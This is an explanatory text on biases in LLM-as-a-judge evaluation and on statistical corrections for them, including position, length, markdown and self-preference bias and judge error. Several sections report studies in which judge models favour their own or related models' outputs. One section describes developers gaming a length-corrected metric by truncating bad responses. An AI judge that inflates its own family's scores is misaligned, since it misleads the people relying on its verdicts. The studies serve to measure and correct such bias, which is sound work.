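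Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour a response because of where it appears in the prompt. To measure it, the team has the judge compare A's and B's messages on all 500 prompts twice, once with A's message first and once with B's first. Suppose the verdicts come out like this:

| Result across the two orders | Pairs |
|---|---|
| B's message wins both times | 220 |
| A's message wins both times | 180 |
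| The first message wins both times | 70 |
| The second message wins both times | 30 |

The same message wins in both orders in 400 of the 500 pairs, and the verdict flips in the other 100, or 20%. In 70 of those 100 pairs, the message in first place wins both comparisons, and in the other 30 the message in second place wins both. First place also wins once in each of the 400 stable pairs, so it wins 540 of the 1,000 comparisons, or 54%. The two kinds of flip partly cancel out, so the first-place share can be near 50% even when many verdicts are unreliable.

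If the team had always put A first, the assistants would have tied with 250 wins each. If it had always put B first, B would have won 58% of the comparisons. Across both orders, B won 54%.

Norman and colleagues define position bias as how far the first-listed answer's share of wins is from 50%, which is 0.04 in this example. Across their 21 judges, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B on MT-Bench. Minimax M2.7 had a low position bias of 0.020, but its verdict flipped on 18.1% of pairs, the second-highest rate of the 17 judges with published flip rates.

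Some of the high bias scores are hard to interpret. Without ties, the score can't exceed half the flip rate, so Qwen's 0.192 would require flips on at least 38% of pairs, but the study reports 18.9%. Ties may explain the mismatch. If a tie counts as a comparison that the response shown first didn't win, a judge that calls many ties gets a high score without favouring either position. The flip rates are probably a safer measure of position bias.

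Running the judge again in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first response would give the same verdict every time. Gemini 2.5 Flash, like Qwen 3 8B, gave highly repeatable verdicts but had a high bias score (0.125).

Flip rates also depend on the benchmark. The average rose from 9.9% on MT-Bench to 17.3% on JudgeBench, and GPT-4o-mini's rate rose from 12.7% to 38.0%, but Claude Opus 4.6's rate fell from 3.8% to 2.2%.

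Closely matched responses can produce even more flips. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) had four judges compare summaries of 200 science articles from the Guardian. The summaries were similar in length, and the judges had to pick a winner. Between 24% and 53% of verdicts flipped, depending on the judge and the prompt layout.

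The layout also affected which position the judge favoured. When the article came before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first summary both times in 52% of pairs and the second both times in 1%. When the article came after the summaries, the figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article.

The direction of the order effect also varies in other tests. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judges, the first place had the advantage on every criterion. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 order-affected verdicts on a set of summaries. It picked the summary in second place both times in 794 of them, and the one in first place both times in only one. The team therefore can't correct for a direction without first testing its own judge and prompt.

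### What it costs to remove the effect of order

The usual remedy is to run the judge on both orders and record a tie when the verdict flips. This doubles the number of judge calls, from 500 to 1,000 for the team, and leaves fewer clear verdicts.

Soumik tested this remedy on five judges between April and June 2025. Agreement with people on MT-Bench rose by 0.7 to 4.7 percentage points, but agreement on LLMBar fell by 1.5 to 11.1 points. One response in each LLMBar pair is clearly better, so a tie always counts as wrong, while a single verdict would be right about half the time on pairs where the verdict flips with the order. The team's win rate gives a tie half a point, so this penalty doesn't apply to it.

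A stable verdict can still be wrong. The four judges in *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) matched JudgeBench's correct answer on only 60% to 69% of stable pairs.

A cheaper option is to show each pair once, in random order, and add a term for the first place to the Bradley–Terry model. *DIAL* (2026) describes models of this kind, which in their simplest form look like this:

chance that the first response wins = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_first − θ_second + δ))

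In the team's example, A wins 50% when it is first and B wins 58% when it is first. Solving the two equations gives δ = 0.16 for the first position and a lead of 0.16 for B, which again corresponds to a win rate of 54%. This method needs half as many calls, but it can't show which verdicts would have flipped. It also assumes that the first position has the same advantage on every prompt.

Letting the judge call a tie may not by itself make its verdicts more consistent when the order of the responses is swapped. When Zarei and colleagues added an "Equal" option, the share of pairs with inconsistent verdicts rose in six of eight settings, partly because judges often picked a winner in one order and "Equal" in the other. They then had judges assess four criteria separately and write an analysis before each comparison. Using both the analysis and the "Equal" option cut inconsistency by 44% to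 65% compared with assessing the criteria separately without either.

With that remedy, the same summary won both times in only 9% to 29% of comparisons, and in most of the rest the judge called a tie both times. GPT-4o-mini was also more inconsistent in one layout (36%) than with the original simple question (28%).

### The length-controlled win rate

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer or shorter responses of equal quality. It became a problem for AlpacaEval because developers could raise a model's score by making it write more. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 Turbo won 22.9% of comparisons against its own ordinary responses when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

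Their remedy is a regression that estimates how much of each preference goes with length. For a model m and the baseline b:

chance that m wins = logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b) × γ_x]

The function logistic(z) is 1 / (1 + e^−z), as in the Bradley–Terry model. The formula adds up three parts:

- **Model:** θ_m − θ_b is the difference in strength between the two models.
- **Length:** d is the length of m's response minus the length of the baseline's, and s is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function flattens out, so each further increase in length matters less. φ is the size of the length effect.
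- **Prompt:** γ_x is the difficulty of prompt x, and ψ_m − ψ_b allows difficulty to affect the two models differently.

After fitting the formula, the program sets d to zero and averages the predicted chances over all the prompts. This estimates what the win rate would have been if both models' responses had been equally long.

Suppose the team fits this to its own comparison, with A as the baseline and the prompt term ignored, and estimates B's strength relative to A as −0.07 and the length effect φ as 0.30. When B's message is one standard deviation longer, length adds 0.30 × tanh(1), or 0.23, so B's predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.16), or 54%. With equal lengths, B's chance would be logistic(−0.07), or 48%, and A would be ahead.

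GPT-4 Turbo's scores ranged from 22.9% for the concise version to 64.3% for the detailed version before the correction, and from 41.9% to 51.6% after it. The correction also improved agreement with the ranking from human votes. It needs no extra calls to the judge, but it has two weaknesses.

A developer can exploit the length correction by cutting a model's bad responses down to a few characters, because the regression then attributes the losses to shortness. One version of GPT-4 treated this way scored 3.7% on the uncorrected measure and 25.9% on the corrected one. A penalty on large values of φ reduced the corrected score to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected score.

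The method also needs short and long responses from every model, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out. If B's messages were always much longer than A's, the team would have no data on how B does at equal length, so the corrected figure would be a guess.

### Why two tests of length bias disagree

Two studies measured length bias in newer judges and reached very different results. All five of Soumik's judges were also among the 21 that Norman and colleagues tested:

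| Judge | Correlation between length and verdict, Norman and colleagues | Preference for the longer of two versions, Soumik |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

The first column gives the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict for ordinary MT-Bench responses. It was below 0.011 for all 21 judges. Those responses also differ in accuracy, relevance and tone. A judge could favour the longer of two equally good responses and still show little correlation, because other differences determine most of the verdicts.

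The second column shows the effect of length alone. For each of 50 questions, a model wrote a response and then a padded version with no new facts, which raised the average length from 64 words to 178. The score is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer version minus the share in which it chose the shorter. If Llama called no ties, its score of +0.44 means it chose the longer version 72% of the time. Claude's score of −0.12 means it chose the shorter version in only six more pairs than the longer, so this preference could be chance unless it called many ties.

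The near-zero correlations are still surprising. On summaries of uncontrolled length, Zarei and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.25, and the longer summary won 74% of the time. How Norman and colleagues calculated their correlations might be part of the reason. They showed each pair in both orders, and if they attached the same length difference to both verdicts without reversing its sign, any preference for length would cancel out. They warn against concluding that length bias has disappeared, since they used only one judge prompt and one measure.

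The padding test is more useful to the team than the others, but it needs a control. As a control, Soumik also cut 25 long, complete answers to about 40% of their length, and the judges preferred the complete version 88% to 100% of the time. A good judge should prefer complete answers to shortened ones but show no preference for padding.

*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a related test that pads only the worse of two answers and checks whether the verdict changes. This is closer to the error the team fears most, in which a bad reply gets a better verdict because it is longer.

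No prompt that Soumik tried removed the length preference from every judge. Asking for step-by-step reasoning moved GPT-4o from −0.04 to +0.26.

Another remedy is to control length before judging. Zarei and colleagues gave each summary a word limit, counted the words with a program and sent the summary back for revision until it met the limit. The longer summary then won only 57% of the time. This method requires extra calls to the candidate models, and repeated rewriting can change the content. It would also be wrong for the team, which wants to know how A and B write when nobody corrects their length.

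### Testing for a preference for markdown

Markdown is a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text. Soumik tested its effect with 50 pairs of responses that had the same content, one in markdown and one in plain prose, and showed each pair in both orders. The score works like the one for padding, so +1 means the judge always chose markdown.

| Judge | Preference for markdown |
|---|---|
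| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 |

Soumik calls this the largest of the biases tested, and it was for four of the five judges. The exception was Llama, whose bias toward padded responses was slightly stronger. Position bias was at most 0.04 when judges compared two identical responses, but that test is easy because a judge can call a tie.

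To find out whether people share the preference, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions in 30 pairs. They picked markdown 57% of the time on average, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the judges and 53% for GPT-4o. Two people are too few for a precise figure, but the gap for the Gemini judges is too large to be explained by the small sample. The preference also varied by topic. Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and had no preference in creative writing.

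The study compared nine set-ups: a basic prompt with no remedy, and eight remedies. Besides the four in the table below, these were repeated votes by one judge, a panel from several companies, a reference answer, and a larger combination. The "combined" column means both orders, a rubric and reasoning together. The figures are for agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench pairs, with changes in percentage points:

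| Judge | Basic prompt | Both orders | Rubric | Reasoning | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | +0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | +0.8 | +2.0 | +7.2 | +11.5 |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | +1.5 | −1.0 | +0.4 | +0.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | +3.0 | +2.2 | +1.0 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | +4.7 | +2.0 | +2.0 | +7.5 |
| Calls per pair | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

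Only three of the 20 changes, Claude's two larger gains and Flash's gain from the combination, remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With the combination, Llama's agreement on LLMBar fell from 66.5% to 53.5%. Reasoning alone, which needs one call, raised Claude's agreement there from 74% to 87%.

The combined remedy gave Claude its largest gain in agreement with people but raised its preference for markdown from 0.68 to 0.73. Reasoning alone reduced that preference to 0.49, which is still large. The instruction "Ignore its length and layout" in the team's own prompt may not be enough either, so it is worth testing with pairs like these.

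A more direct remedy is to convert both responses to plain text before the judge sees them. This requires no extra calls, but it also removes any layout that helps the reader.

### Regression on style features

A regression can also adjust for formatting afterwards. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) added four features to the Bradley–Terry model for Chatbot Arena's human votes: length, and the numbers of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each feature enters the formula as a relative difference:

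chance that the left response wins = logistic(θ_left − θ_right + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

z = (left value − right value) / (left value + right value)

Responses of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, while responses of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. The program rescales each z so that the coefficients γ are comparable, and it fits the coefficients together with the models' strengths. The strengths then estimate how the models would compare if their styles were the same.

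Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists rose to 0.111, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists. A team that adjusts for formatting alone may therefore be adjusting partly for length.

These results don't contradict Soumik's. The votes came from people, and the responses differed in content as well as style.

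*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) applied the same regression to Arena-Hard, where a judge model gives the verdicts. In *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), controlling for length lowered one small model's score on Arena-Hard's difficult prompts from 20.4 to 17.3.

Like the length-controlled win rate, this method needs no extra calls, but it works only if the feature being tested varies across each model's responses. This can be a serious problem for formatting. If B uses bullet points in every message and A never does, no regression can separate the effect of the bullets from the effect of B.

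### When length or layout is a real merit

All these corrections assume that the feature has no value in itself. If answers are longer because they contain more useful information, removing the effect of length also removes real differences in quality. LMSYS gives the example of a worked explanation for a reasoning question, which makes an answer both longer and better.

In the original human comparisons in *JudgmentBench* (2026), the longer output was also the one designed to be better 99.3% of the time, so no analysis of those comparisons could separate length from quality. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on a French chatbot website, reaches a similar conclusion about formatting. The votes are consistent both with users simply liking a tidy layout and with stronger models organising their answers better.

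Asking people about the same pairs shows whether their preferences match a judge's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) had a model rewrite responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as jargon, while keeping others, such as length, roughly the same. It then compared people's preferences on 100 examples per feature with the choices of models trained to predict human preferences.

In *PRIMEAPE*, GPT-4o-mini's preference for longer responses was 11.3 percentage points stronger than people's, while Qwen2.5-7B's was 1.9 points weaker. Removing the whole length effect from Qwen's verdicts would therefore take them further from human judgement.

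Suppose the team makes 100 pairs of replies with the same content, one with bullet points and one without. People choose the bulleted reply in 55 pairs, and the judge chooses it in 80. The judge's bias is the 25-point gap between them. People's slight preference for bullets may be a reason to use them.

How to treat length also depends on the prompt. In the nut-allergy prompt, code already enforces the 40-word limit, so extra words within that limit deserve no credit unless they help the guest. But when a guest asks about parking, dogs and opening hours, a complete reply must be longer than one that answers a single question, and length control could remove credit the complete reply earned.

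The team should give the judge each reply in the format the guest will see. If guests read the replies as text messages, markdown may appear as stray asterisks, and the judge's input should include them. If the company's software strips the markdown before sending, the team should strip it before judging.

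## Testing whether a judge favours its own model family

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own output, or that of related models, more than its quality warrants. It is harder to test for than bias from length or layout, because the team can't change which model wrote a reply while keeping the text the same.

The main difficulty is that a judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. Suppose a judge compares its own answers with another model's in 100 pairs and picks its own 60 times. If people find the judge's answer better in 55 of those pairs, at most 5 points need explaining. Those 5 points are the difference between two kinds of mistake:

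| | Pairs | Judge picks its own answer |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the judge's answer | 55 | 48 |
| People prefer the other answer | 45 | 12 |

The judge wrongly picked its own answer 12 times and wrongly rejected it 7 times. The 12 wrong picks may not all be due to self-preference, because they come from questions on which the judge had written the worse answer, and a model that struggles with a question may also struggle to grade answers to it. If the judge would also have picked another model's equally bad answer in 11 of the 45 pairs where its own answer was worse, only one of the 12 mistakes points to self-preference.

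*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that, on tasks with known answers, stronger models preferred their own answers more, but mostly because those answers were better. Judges wrongly preferred their own answers particularly on items they had answered badly.

### Early evidence that models recognise their own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. GPT-4 could tell its own summaries from those of people and the other two models with 73.5% accuracy. After training on 500 examples, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 exceeded 90% accuracy. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them.

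Some of that preference had to be undeserved, because when two models judged the same pairs, their preferences for their own summaries added up to more than 100%. But the study had no human verdicts on the pairs to show which model was wrong. Panickssery and colleagues also acknowledge that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference.

### Swapping in another model's bad answer

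Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, added the missing control:

1. Find questions on which the judge's own answer was worse than an opponent's.
2. Show the judge both answers, and record the probability that it picks its own.
3. Replace the judge's answer with one from a third model that was also worse than the opponent's, and ask again.
4. Subtract the second probability from the first.

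They reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 models and nine datasets. Here are four of the results:

| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Difference from the control, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, news summaries | 47.2% | −22.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 32.9% | −4.7 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, mathematics | 54.1% | +20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, multiple-choice exam | 65.4% | +23.3 |

The GPT-4 result comes from a repeat of one of Panickssery and colleagues' experiments. With the control, GPT-4 was more likely to pick another model's worse summary than its own.

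On average, the control reduced measured self-preference by 89.6%, and half of the results lost statistical significance. The conference's lay summary of *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* attributes most reported self-preference to experimental design, but it wrongly describes the 89.6% average reduction as a share of reported instances. A judge whose measured self-preference falls below zero counts as a reduction of more than 100%, which raises the average. The reduction for Qwen2.5-72B on mathematics was 63%, though that result is based on only 20 questions.

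The control is imperfect because two answers can both lose to the opponent without being equally bad. Roytburg and colleagues tried two stricter ways of matching answers and got similar results. They accept that self-preference exists, and they found that larger models still tended to show more of it.

### Twenty judges and answers of equal quality

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether models prefer their own answers to others of similar quality. Twenty models answered 100 AlpacaEval prompts, and two other models scored every answer out of ten. Two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with equal ones from other models, in both orders, and a choice counted only if it was the same in both. As a baseline, each model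 did the same with equal pairs written entirely by other models.

| Judge | Picks its own answer | Baseline | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 56.8% | 41.6% | +15.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 39.5% | 37.1% | +2.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

Of the 20 models, eight favoured their own answers, nine favoured other models' answers, and three showed almost no bias either way. LongCat favoured itself the most, even though it was the best at picking the better answer when the scores were far apart (87% correct).

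I would trust the direction of the largest results more than their exact size.

The two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on average, about twice the limit for calling answers equal, so some of the pairs counted as equal probably weren't. The baseline counts each outside pair once for each answer, so it can't exceed 50% and mainly corrects for how often the judge is indecisive. If a judge favours bullet points and also uses a lot of them in its own answers, the result will still look like self-preference.

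The two studies can both be right. They tested mostly different models, one on answers that deserved to lose and the other on answers that deserved a tie, and both found some judges with positive self-preference and some with negative. The average over Yang, Hu and colleagues' 20 judges is only +1.7 points because large positive and negative results nearly cancel out. So judges may show little self-preference on average while a particular judge shows a lot. The team needs to test the judge it plans to use, and it can't assume a more capable one will be fairer.

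### Telling the judge who wrote the response

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested for self-preference with writing style removed as a factor. Ten models each chose sets of 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200, then scored their own and one another's sets from 1 to 7. Seven gave their own sets higher scores on average. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its sets highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after the researchers adjusted for set quality and judge strictness and excluded two judges that gave almost everything the same score.

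They then told the judges that a set was "your own selection" or came from "another language model". The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points compared with the "other" label, regardless of who had made the set. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for sets labelled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for sets labelled as another model's.

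The effect was smaller on full research proposals, about 0.2 points on a ten-point overall scale, and the "own" label slightly lowered the scores for feasibility. Neither test covered instruction following. Still, the team gains nothing by telling the judge which assistant wrote a reply, so it should remove names from the prompt and the replies.

### Self-preference with yes/no criteria

The team's judge mostly answers yes/no questions, which leave less room for subjective judgement. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 judges on requirements that code can check. It measured how often each judge marked a requirement as met when the response had failed it. The self-preference ratio is this rate for the judge's own responses divided by the rate for unrelated models' responses, so a ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

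On IFEval, Qwen3-235B wrongly passed 80.0% of its own failures and 61.7% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 1.30. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but most of those results could be due to chance. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47, for example, comes from seven mistakes on 32 failures.

The ratios were much higher on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark where the judge had to decide whether a program would pass a test. GPT-5 wrongly passed 38.0% of its own failures and only 1.9% of unrelated models' failures, a ratio of 20. This is partly because a strong model's bugs are harder to spot. On tests that both GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had failed, the ratio was 5.5. GPT-5 may also repeat, as a judge, the misunderstanding that caused the bug, which would inflate its score without being favouritism.

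HealthBench has no code checks, so Pombal and colleagues compared each judge with the majority vote of five judges. GPT-5 gave itself about 4.6 points out of 100 more than its usual leniency would predict, enough to change the ranking of models with similar scores. Self-preference was stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on criteria about accuracy. On IFEval, it was also stronger when judges compared two responses than when they graded each criterion separately. The team's comparison of tone is therefore more susceptible to self-preference than its four yes/no questions.

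### Candidates trained on the judge's text

A judge can also favour a model from another company if that model was trained on the judge's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained copies of the same small model on 30,000 responses from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3. The models that wrote those responses then judged the trained copies against each other.

Suppose the GPT-4o student beats the Gemini student in 60% of comparisons when GPT-4o judges, and in 40% when Gemini judges. Its average win rate is 50%, and 60% is 20% higher than that, so its leakage score is 20%. The published score averages this over both students. Both judges grade the same responses, so a difference in the students' quality can't explain the gap.

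The score fell as the judge became less closely related to the model that wrote the training text:

| Judge's relation to the model that wrote the training text | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The same model | 23.6% |
| The writer had itself trained on the judge's text | 19.3–22.3% |
| Same family and series, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o | 8.9% |
| Same family, older series, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o | 2.8% |

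These figures are for GPT and Gemini. Leakage between GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 was close to zero, so the effect isn't universal.

The judges were no better than chance at recognising their own students' responses. But a small trained classifier correctly identified which of the three students had written a response 82.4% of the time, so the responses did contain signs of their source. Having another model rewrite the responses in a neutral style cut the GPT and Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%. The team can ask its suppliers what text they trained on, but most developers don't disclose this.

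### Hiding the author or changing the judge

Hiding which model wrote a response is easy and prevents the label effect, but the judge can still respond to a familiar style. Changing the prompt has had mixed results. Li and colleagues tested GPT-4 on human-labelled pairs that included a response from one of its student models, and measured how much more often its errors favoured the student than the opponent. The gap was 17.8 points with the basic prompt, 18.3 with a prompt meant to reduce the bias, and 15.6 with step-by-step reasoning. Adjusting the verdicts with a separate set of examples reduced the gap most, to 7.3 points.

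More reasoning does not reliably reduce self-preference. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* found that reasoning reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they applied their control, and Pombal and colleagues saw no reduction on IFEval. Yang, Hu and colleagues had four biased judges compare answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the majority deciding. This cut self-preference by 31.5% on average, though most of the reduction came from LongCat.

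Using a judge from an unrelated family is simpler. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) suggests reserving one model family for judging, but warns that some bias may remain because different companies train on much of the same text. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reports evidence that familiarity with the text contributes to same-family preference. In panels where no judge graded its own output, 61% of that preference disappeared after adjusting for the probability each judge assigned to the text.

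*CoEval* (2026) drops any judge that comes from the same company as the candidate, though this made no difference to its own results. When the team compares two assistants, this rule can remove a different judge for each, and a difference in strictness between the two panels could then decide the ranking. Using a judge unrelated to both assistants avoids this problem.

### Why a panel helps less than its size suggests

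Using several judges, as AA-Briefcase does, limits the effect of any one judge's bias. To guard against bias, *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) hides the source of each response, uses three judges from families unrelated to the models under test, and accepts a finding only if it holds for each judge alone.

Panels can't remove a mistake that all their members make. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that all nine members of a panel were wrong on 5.1% of items, or 51 in total. If their errors had been independent, this would have happened less than once. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth depends on its size, k, and the average correlation between two judges' errors, r:

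effective votes = k / [1 + (k − 1) × r]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. Three would be equivalent to 1.7, and no number of judges with that correlation could exceed 2.6 (1/0.391).

Pombal and colleagues found the same problem with self-preference. A majority vote of five judges from different families cut GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench from 20 to 4.2, still above 1. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. Even among requirements that every candidate had failed, the judges tended to wrongly pass the same ones. The quality of a panel's members mattered more than the number of families they came from, so adding a weak judge for variety may not help.

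### A test for the team's judge

If the team's judge comes from the same family as the model behind B, the team can reuse its 200 human-graded replies and add a control judge from a family unrelated to either assistant. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* uses such a control and reports a bias only if the related judge differs from the control in the expected direction and the 95% interval for the difference excludes zero.

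Say that people failed 40 of the replies, 22 from A and 18 from B:

| | A's bad replies passed | B's bad replies passed |
|---|---|---|
| Related judge | 7 of 22 (32%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |
| Control judge | 7 of 22 (32%) | 7 of 18 (39%) |

The related judge is more lenient towards B, but so is the control judge, so B's bad replies are probably harder to catch. Only one reply remains as possible evidence of self-preference, which is far too little to settle the question. The team would need people to grade more of the replies that either judge passes. It should also run the same test on the comparisons of tone, using the verdict from each order separately. *Who Judges Matters* points out that recording a tie whenever the verdict changes with the order can hide a family preference in those pairs.

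## Correcting for judge error and stating the uncertainty

B won 270 of the team's 500 pairwise comparisons, or 54%. Another 500 customer requests would have given a slightly different number, even with the same assistants and the same judge. A 95% confidence interval shows how large this sampling error could be. It depends on the win rate, p, and the number of comparisons, n:

interval = p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

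With 270 wins in 500, B's win rate is 54%, plus or minus 4.4 points (49.6% to 58.4%). If the team repeated the exercise many times with fresh requests, about 95% of the intervals would contain the win rate this judge would give B over all such requests. This interval includes 50%, so the team hasn't established that B leads.

With 5,000 prompts and the same win rate, the interval would shrink to 52.6–55.4%, and B's lead with this judge would be clear. But suppose people would prefer B in only 51% of pairs, and the judge adds three points because it favors B's bullet points. Collecting more verdicts from the same judge wouldn't remove that bias, so the average would stay near 54%. The interval from 5,000 prompts would then exclude the 51% that people would give, which the wider interval from 500 happens to include.

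A judge's scores also vary from run to run. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, had GPT-4o mini grade samples of 200 responses ten times. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide, about the same as the typical gap between neighbouring models in its ranking.

### Working back from the judge's errors

To correct the judge's bias, the team needs two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of good replies that the judge passes, and specificity is the share of bad replies that it fails. The replies that the judge passes are a mixture of good ones and bad ones:

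observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge passes 69% of A's 300 written replies and 72% of B's. Its sensitivity is 0.9 for both assistants, but its specificity is 0.8 on A and 0.7 on B, perhaps because B's bad replies read more smoothly. The true rate is 0.49/0.7 for A and 0.42/0.6 for B, both equal to 70%.

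| | Good replies passed | Bad replies passed | All replies passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 189 of 210 | 18 of 90 | 207 of 300 (69%) |
| B | 189 of 210 | 27 of 90 | 216 of 300 (72%) |

B's whole lead consists of nine extra bad replies that the judge let through.

The uncorrected score can be too high or too low. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge with the same error rates as the team's judge has on B. Such a judge overstates true rates below 75% and understates those above. An assistant with a true rate of 50% would score 60%, and one with a true rate of 90% would score 84%, so a real gap of 40 points would look like 24.

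The same formula works for win rates without ties. Sensitivity is then how often the judge picks B when people prefer B, and specificity is how often it picks A when people prefer A.

### The correction has its own uncertainty

In practice, the team has to estimate the judge's error rates from a calibration set, a small sample that both people and the judge have graded. It has 100 such replies from each assistant. Suppose B's came out like this:

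| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 64 | 9 |
| Judge fails | 6 | 21 |

Sensitivity is 64/70, or 91%, and specificity is 21/30, or 70%. Thirty bad replies are not many, and the interval should reflect that. The method that Lee and colleagues adopt starts from this variance:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² × q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁] / (q₁ + q₀ − 1)²

Here p is the pass rate on the n replies that only the judge graded, and θ is the corrected rate. The judge's sensitivity is q₁, estimated from m₁ good replies, and its specificity is q₀, estimated from m₀ bad ones. A weak judge makes the denominator small, which magnifies every source of error.

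The judge passed 143 of B's other 200 replies (71.5%). The correction lowers this to 67.6%, plus or minus 15 points. The 100 human grades alone give 70%, plus or minus 9 points, so the team would have had a more precise estimate without the judge.

With real judges, this correction can easily do no better than using human labels alone. Even with unlimited judge verdicts and a large calibration set, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs more than about 0.85 on both before the correction can help. At 0.9, the correction helps only when the true rate is between 17% and 83%. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena votes, and none was accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval.

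The corrected intervals were reliable in simulations with 1,000 judged responses and 200 calibration labels, containing the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected score almost never contained it, except at a few true rates where the judge's errors cancelled out. On Chatbot Arena, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge, the corrected intervals contained the true rate in 95% to 99% of trials and were 18 to 27 points wide.

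### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, introduced in 2023, uses the same labels without estimating the two error rates. It adds the average human-minus-judge difference on the labelled sample to the judge's average over all replies. The judge passed 72% of all of B's replies. On the labelled sample, it passed 73% and people passed 70%, a difference of −3 percentage points. The corrected pass rate is therefore 69%.

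If the labelled replies are a random sample, this estimate has no systematic error, even if the judge is biased. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) explains that each extra judge verdict then makes the estimate more precise without adding bias. Extra verdicts reduce only the error in the 0.72, since the error in the −0.03 depends on how many replies people grade.

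The original method takes the judge's average over only the replies that people didn't grade. Van der Laan and van der Laan (2026), in *"Calibeating" Prediction-Powered Inference*, point out that this can waste information. A later version, PPI++, instead chooses how much weight, λ, to give the judge:

estimate = people's average + λ × (judge's average on the other replies − judge's average on the labelled replies)

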